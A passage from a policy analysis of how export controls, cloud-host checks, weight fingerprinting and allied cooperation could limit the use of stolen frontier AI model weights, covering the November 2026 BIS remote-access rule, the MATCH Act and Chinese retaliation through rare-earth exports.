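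TPP also measures only arithmetic and ignores memory. The rule treats an H200 as equal to an H100, although the H200 was far better at giving fast answers in SemiAnalysis' tests. IFP's complaint about the chip rules applies here too, because the threshold poorly measures how well rented chips would run a stolen model.

Unlike most chip controls, the rule can affect chips that are already installed. A foreign data centre that begins using them to provide restricted access needs permission from BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. To reduce a thief's compute within weeks, a government could do more by refusing these licences than by restricting new chip sales.

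According to Holland & Knight, a seller may also need a licence if it has reason to know that a data centre's customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one, even if the customer isn't Chinese. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, but not models that generate text.

BIS now says its 2023 rule already required a licence for chips going to a data centre if a Chinese company would use more than half of the data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Nvidia has nevertheless indicated that it won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live.

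The new rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips were never exported. Chinese companies have rented there before. ServerNews' *Безоблачно* cites trade-press reports that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, rented advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle, and that other Chinese companies have used Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds since at least 2023. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants Congress to have BIS require licences for this kind of access too. Running a stolen American model in an American data centre would be risky, however, because the FBI could get a warrant and seize the servers.

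### Chinese companies in foreign data centres

Before November, large Chinese companies could rent a lot of compute abroad. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a report that ByteDance was using about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. Together, those chips have 108 times the TPP that the new rule allows without a licence. At the roughly eight users per chip that SemiAnalysis measured for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, they could run around 288,000 agents at once.

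Other examples are smaller or less certain. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips in Indonesia in a deal worth up to $100 million, according to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding INF Tech as a customer. The House committee also cites a report that Alibaba trained its Qwen models in Southeast Asia. The US government has alleged that Moonshot used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

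These accounts come from the press and from officials who favour tighter controls, and they describe companies working on their own models. But they are fairly good evidence that a Chinese company could rent enough foreign chips to use a stolen model on a large scale, at least until the rule took effect. BIS will decide licences case by case, so how much of that capacity remains after February depends on which ones it grants.

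### What a host could notice

A thief who rents chips has to put the stolen weights on somebody else's machines. Unlike a company renting chips for its own model, the thief has a lot to fear if the host discovers which model it is. The host could close the account and give the payment records to the police, who could seize the server. A dishonest employee of the host could also copy the weights, so the thief faces much the same security problem that the developer failed to solve.

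Just by selling the service, the host learns who the customer claims to be, who pays, which chips they use and for how long. Tang and Tran note that cloud providers already measure usage for billing and can, in principle, cut off access immediately. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* says the 2024 proposal would also have required providers to keep foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and phone numbers, and a record of each network address that used the account. These records could help police trace a thief once they had a reason to look for him. An unusually large order from a new company might also prompt the host to ask questions.

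But none of this would show that the model was stolen. A company serving DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which anyone can download, needs similar servers and uses them in much the same way as someone running a closed model of similar size. Running open-weight models is an ordinary business, so hosts can't treat it as suspicious.

To tell the models apart, the host would have to examine the customer's files or the chips' memory. Cloud companies generally promise not to do this, and many business customers choose a cloud partly because of that promise. Customers also routinely encrypt their data, and some newer chips can keep it hidden from the host even while processing it. The US Stored Communications Act limits what providers can give the government without a subpoena or other legal process, as CDT points out. A court order would overcome that limit for a known suspect, but investigators would first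 need to identify the suspect.

Tang and Tran's memo draws on a working group convened by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The group's members were more cautious about monitoring what customers run than about checking where chips are. Identifying what a customer is running often requires much more detailed data, and most of the customers affected would be honest.

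### Recognising a stolen model

Developers could give hosts a digital fingerprint of each closed model, a short number calculated from the weights. The host's software would fingerprint the model files it could read in the same way and look for a match. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the weights, and nobody at the host would have to read the customer's data. Technology companies already use shared lists of fingerprints to find known images of child sexual abuse.

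A developer could give hosts the fingerprints as soon as training finished, so a match might be the first sign that someone had stolen the model.

Developers could also compare how models behave. If OpenAI suspected that a public service was running one of its models, it could send the service a set of questions and compare the answers with its own model's. This doesn't require access to the host's machines, but it wouldn't find a thief who used the model privately. It could also produce false matches, since a model trained on OpenAI's outputs may give similar answers.

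Weights may contain traces of their history, like the patterns in Chinese open models that suggested they had been trained on Blackwell chips. Anyone can examine an open model's weights, but a host would have the harder task of finding one closed model among thousands of customers' deployments, many of which it can't read.

Developers and a cloud company could test this without a theft. They could place copies of a closed model, including modified ones, among many ordinary deployments, then count how many of the copies the host's software found and how many honest customers it flagged. A low false alarm rate would be important. If hosts checked 100,000 deployments, one of them stolen, and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 100 honest customers would come under suspicion along with the thief. At one in a million, probably no honest customers would.

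The 2024 proposal and the November rule both focus on who the customer is and how much compute is involved, so a fingerprint scheme would need a new rule or a voluntary agreement between developers and cloud companies. An agreement might not be hard to start, since Google is both a developer and a cloud company, but it would have to include many smaller hosts.

### States would rather use their own chips

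A state that stole a frontier model would probably keep it on its own chips. China has more than enough, so it has little reason to put the weights on a foreign company's servers.

Renting could still help a state indirectly, because its companies could do their ordinary work on rented chips and leave more chips at home for the stolen model. According to the House committee, Chinese companies train their most advanced models in foreign data centres and use domestic chips mostly for less demanding inference. If the November rule forced all the rented work back to China, about a million H100e of demand would move to a domestic stock of roughly three million. Beijing could still give the stolen model priority, but its companies would have fewer chips for everything else. This may be the rule's main effect on a state thief, even if the stolen weights never leave China.

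A mid-sized Chinese company acting on its own has more reason to rent. MiniMax or Z.ai could rent around 10,000 H100s with its research budget, about 13 times the new threshold. It would need a host with a licence to use that many in a foreign data centre. It could also rent from a Chinese cloud company, which American officials have no practical way to inspect.

Criminals are the thieves most likely to need rented chips. A server of eight H200s costs about $240,000 to buy but $390 a day to rent, or about $71,000 for six months. The November rule would do little to stop them, because eight chips are about 1% of the threshold and many criminals have no link to the listed countries. Identity checks like those proposed in 2024 would be more useful against them than tighter chip controls, although the proposal covered only American providers and their foreign resellers. Closing a criminal group's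 account would delay the group and might give police a lead, but it wouldn't remove copies of the weights kept elsewhere.

### What the checks cost everyone else

Under the November rule, a foreign data centre may have to show Nvidia or another supplier how it checks its customers and whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them. If it refuses or can't provide the information, BIS presumes the supplier knows about a violation unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give data centres the right to demand this information, and advises companies to prepare for interrupted service and lost revenue. In the five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, American-owned companies, unlike their local competitors, can avoid the new licence requirement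 if their suppliers file monthly reports.

The 2024 proposal would have affected far more people. CDT said cloud companies would have had to ask Americans to prove they were American, and that keeping so much data on foreign customers might break European privacy law. The trade group i2Coalition (2024) objected that the proposal ignored "market realities" about which companies can see customer information. The group wanted the government to promote industry programmes against abuse first.

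Some members of Tang and Tran's working group thought a well-chosen threshold would affect only very large clusters and spare ordinary researchers and start-ups. That seems right, but it would also spare a criminal with one or two servers. A check that could find such a criminal would have to cover many small customers, nearly all of them honest.

Few large hosts can avoid American rules by being based abroad, because the rules apply to the chips wherever they are. Chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to figures from Stanford's AI Index cited in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. A host that uses only Huawei chips has less to lose, although BIS has warned that using those chips may itself break American export law. Tang and Tran expect that tighter cloud rules could push some customers towards hosts outside the United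 States, or back to buying chips, including smuggled ones.

American officials can threaten to cut off a foreign host's supply of new chips, but they can't enter its building or switch off its servers. If the local government won't help, a thief's rented server could keep running on the chips the host already has.

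## Whether allied and third countries would hold the line

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but they depend on foreign companies to make the chips, supply much of the factory equipment and run many of the data centres. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a CSIS study, quotes an American official who warned after the October 2022 export controls took effect that they would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". After a theft, the United States would need help from the same countries more quickly.

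### Who controls what

The last column of the table is a rough estimate, based on what each product does.

| Place | What it supplies | How soon a cut-off would affect China's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most advanced AI chips, made by TSMC | Months, through fewer new chips |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix and Samsung | Months, once stockpiles run out |
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | Years, or less if ASML stopped servicing installed machines |
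| Japan | Other chipmaking equipment, mainly from Tokyo Electron | Years |
| Germany | Zeiss optics for ASML's best machines | Years |
| Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours | Data centres that rent to Chinese companies | Days or weeks |
| Gulf states | Large data centres | Days or weeks, for any Chinese customers |

The United States, Europe and Japan account for 89% of the value added in chipmaking equipment, according to the American Action Forum. The American share is 41%, so the United States can't cut off the supply alone.

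ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which chip factories need to print the finest circuits. The Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019, and the House Select Committee on the CCP credits this with stopping China from making the most advanced chips at scale. But most Chinese factories could still buy the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Chinese companies spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024. Five companies already under American restrictions were among the equipment suppliers' top customers between 2022 and 2024. The committee wants tighter controls but concedes that suppliers have a strong commercial reason to resist them.

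South Korea has even more to lose. About 60% of its chip exports went to customers in China in 2022, including companies such as Apple that assemble products there.

Data-centre capacity in host countries has also grown quickly. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

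### How far American rules extend abroad

BIS can restrict some foreign goods without asking a foreign government. Under the foreign direct product rule, it requires a licence for a product made abroad if American technology or software was used directly to make the product or the equipment that produced it. TSMC uses American equipment, so it needs a licence to send an advanced AI chip to China even if no American company handles the chip.

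In December 2024 BIS applied the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip. It counted chips made with American machines as American-origin, a definition that covers "effectively all chips on earth", according to the CSIS study. The same update covered HBM made in South Korea. Washington therefore wouldn't have to wait for Taiwan or South Korea to pass a law if a theft led it to block new shipments of chips or memory.

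US export controls restrict foreign companies' services much less than their goods. One rule bars Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories, but it doesn't apply to Dutch or Japanese engineers. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service equipment in Chinese factories where their American competitors can't. BIS also exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, and offered South Korea a possible exemption if it adopted equivalent controls.

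Foreign companies also have to know who their customers are. TSMC didn't know when it made Huawei's dies. The House committee found that even under the tighter rules that followed, Chinese designers BIS hadn't approved could still order some chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM. The November 2026 rule tightens these controls again.

Foreign companies follow BIS rules mainly because they need American parts, software or customers. A Chinese company that already operates without these has little reason to comply, and American inspectors can't easily check whether it does. The committee says that visits to Chinese factories need Beijing's permission, can take weeks or months to arrange, and are escorted.

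### What allies can do under their own laws

Most allied governments built their export controls around international lists of weapons-related goods. The main list for chip equipment comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement. Every member, including Russia, has to agree before an item is added, which Allen and Goldston say can take up to three years. The founding document also forbids aiming the arrangement at any one country.

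Allies can act alone, though. European Union law lets member states restrict unlisted goods for public security, and the Netherlands used this power to restrict chip equipment in 2023. Japan used a 1949 trade law to do the same. Both governments already require licences for much of their best equipment, so after a theft they could refuse those licences without new legislation.

They would find it harder to punish the thief by name. The EU has no equivalent of BIS's Entity List, so to block all sales to a Chinese laboratory that had stolen a model, it would have to use sanctions, which need the agreement of every member state. Japan's list of restricted buyers covers only those involved with weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses.

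Allied controls are also easier to avoid because they don't apply outside the country that imposes them. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to sell South Korea several chemicals used in chipmaking. Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite.

### The one attempt at a worldwide system

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips more or less freely. China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries remained barred from buying them. All other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore, the Gulf states and several EU members, faced quotas.

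The basic quota for each of these countries was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance reportedly used in Malaysia would have exceeded that country's quota by more than 60%. Data-centre companies could get more chips if they met conditions on physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks. The framework also required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training on that scale would take about 112 million hours on an H100 at a quarter of its peak speed and cost around $225 million.

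Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that small orders needed no licence. The limit was about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer. A hacking campaign that needed 600 H200s would have fitted well within that limit.

The framework annoyed several of the governments whose help it needed. Two vice-presidents of the European Commission replied that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the U.S., not a security risk". Nvidia called the rules "unprecedented and misguided". Exporters didn't have to comply with most of the rules until May 15, 2025, and BIS announced that month that it wouldn't enforce them, so nobody knows whether the quotas would have held.

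The November 2026 rule formally rescinds the framework and its tiers. It also extends the licence requirement for advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), the requirement already covered roughly 40 countries. When BIS considers an application from one of the five new countries, it will look at how well that country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* adds that Commerce may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

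Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Such records could help investigators find a large user after a theft.

### Alignment in December 2026

Congress is close to setting a deadline for allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act, introduced in April, would ban sales of advanced DUV lithography machines to anyone in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill also names five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, whose factories would face restrictions on equipment, parts and servicing. American officials would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt equivalent controls. If they failed, Commerce would have to impose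 the controls itself through measures such as the foreign direct product rule.

Congressional leaders have cleared the MATCH Act for the same defence package as the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwells for at least 18 months, and its provisions on remote access may give BIS some of the authority that WilmerHale doubted it had. Eastland reports that an earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned companies like ASML from servicing restricted machines, but that, as a concession, the bill would now let them do so with American permission.

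The Dutch government has openly opposed the bill, calling its effect on ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later, the foreign minister said during a visit to Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) quotes the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, telling parliament that "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it". He planned to seek support from other EU trade ministers. Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, has reason to exaggerate a quarrel between allies, but Dutch officials have said much the same to Western reporters.

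The Netherlands extended its own export controls in September 2024 and January 2025, and Japan announced 21 additions to its list that same January. The Dutch object mainly to who decides on controls, rather than to controls themselves. They also have a commercial interest. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year, down from 29.1% in 2025. ASML's finance chief argues, much as Nvidia's Huang does about chips, that new restrictions would speed up Chinese competitors.

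If the bill became law at the end of December, the 150 days would run out in late May 2027, or late August with the 90-day extension that Zhang describes in the Senate version. Chinese factories could buy more machines until then. They have also found ways to manage without the manufacturers. The House committee cites a report that some factories had upgraded older ASML machines using second-hand parts and outside engineers.

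### How long agreement has taken before

The United States announced its chip controls in October 2022 and reportedly reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan early the next year. The two governments announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan's controls didn't take effect until July and the Dutch ones until September. In June and July 2023, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Japan took nine months to follow the United States and the Netherlands took eleven, both longer than the roughly six months that a stolen model might keep a Chinese laboratory ahead of where its own work would have taken it.

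The United States has sometimes persuaded an ally by sharing intelligence. In 2019, American officials reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified reports on what China might do with ASML's technology, and the Netherlands agreed to limit EUV exports. A 2020 Dutch defence ministry memo concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would raise the chance that a NATO country would someday face advanced weapons made with it.

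In 1987 American intelligence found that Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had violated a Cold War export agreement by selling the Soviet Union milling machines for submarine propellers. Japan overhauled its export laws under pressure from the United States and other allies. The reform could prevent later sales, but the Soviet Union still had the machines, much as a thief would still have the weights.

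Germany moved more slowly. In 2024, American officials asked it to block shipments of Zeiss optics to China, but it was reluctant. It did add some other chipmaking equipment to its national control list that July. German officials told CSIS that this was meant to bring their rules closer to the American ones.

The EU acted fastest after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when it expanded its sanctions on military and dual-use goods. Everyone could see the invasion, and it directly threatened Europe, whereas the theft of model weights would be harder to show to the public.

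### How China could retaliate

China's strongest leverage over a country that joins the controls is probably its dominance in rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. China produced 91% of the world's refined magnet rare earths in 2024, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

Beijing has already used its minerals this way. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which observers widely took as retaliation for new chip controls. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven rare earths, and in October it announced a much broader rule, its own version of the foreign direct product rule, which applied to every country. Foreign companies would have needed China's permission to export products containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare-earth material, or made with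 Chinese rare-earth processing technology, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*.

China suspended the October rule in November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce. As its own concession, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Both governments had begun to treat export controls as something to bargain with, which may make allies wonder how long Washington would keep a new one. An ally could give up sales after a theft, then see Washington reopen its own trade with China a few months later.

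The truce now runs only to January 10, 2027, and the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to January 27. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and are due to meet again in Miami in December. The talks give Washington a reason to avoid new controls, or to keep a theft quiet, while it negotiates. But they don't rule out tightening. BIS issued its data-centre rule on November 16. A UBS analyst quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) says China had warned of countermeasures if the United States went ahead with the rule. Beijing still extended the minerals suspension eight days after the rule was issued, so it seems, so far, to care more about keeping the truce than about opposing the rule.

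China also threatens allies directly. Its ambassador to the Netherlands once said that Dutch cooperation with the American controls "will not be without consequences".

### If the United States announced a theft

Allies' cooperation would depend heavily on who stole the model. If the thief were a criminal group or North Korea, allies could help without risking their trade with China. Their police could ask local data centres to look for the model, and most governments would probably want to help because the thief might attack their networks next.

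If the thief were a Chinese company or the Chinese state, allied governments would first ask for proof. Many would find the accusation easy to believe. In 2023 the Dutch intelligence service called China the greatest threat to Dutch economic security, and Germany's domestic intelligence agency calls it the biggest economic and scientific espionage threat. But proof might depend on the developer's private network records, or on secret sources that American agencies don't want to reveal. Washington might share such evidence with the Netherlands or Japan, but would be less likely to share it with Malaysia or the Gulf states, whose data centres would matter more in the first weeks after a theft.

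Allies might also accept the evidence but object to the controls Washington proposes. Stopping ASML's sales would do almost nothing to limit a stolen model during its six-month lead. If Washington asked the Dutch to stop them, they could reasonably suspect it of using the theft to win an older argument over those sales, especially since one stated aim of the MATCH Act is fair competition between American and foreign equipment makers. A request to suspend particular Chinese customers' access to rented chips would be easier to justify, because the suspension could take effect within days.

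Recent American policy wouldn't help persuade other countries to enforce the controls. In June, Washington barred foreigners, including people in allied countries, from two of Anthropic's models. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that in late November it announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners. The US may also have too few people to negotiate. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that BIS has sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments and lost experts who had worked on earlier agreements.

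Washington could offer allies early access to the model in return for enforcing the controls. Allies would have to defend their networks against the stolen copy, and early access would help them find the weaknesses it could exploit. The offer might persuade them faster than threatening their companies.

Close allies would probably share intelligence and check large data centres within weeks, but new export controls would more likely take most of a year. Governments could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance on what evidence would be enough to act on and which services they would suspend. The MATCH Act may soon provide a test of how quickly allies can adopt controls. If the Netherlands and Japan adopt equivalent controls well within the 150 days, that would show allied governments can move faster than they did in 2023. If they take the whole period and the extension, despite a deadline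 in American law and months of warning, there is little reason to expect a quicker agreement after a theft.
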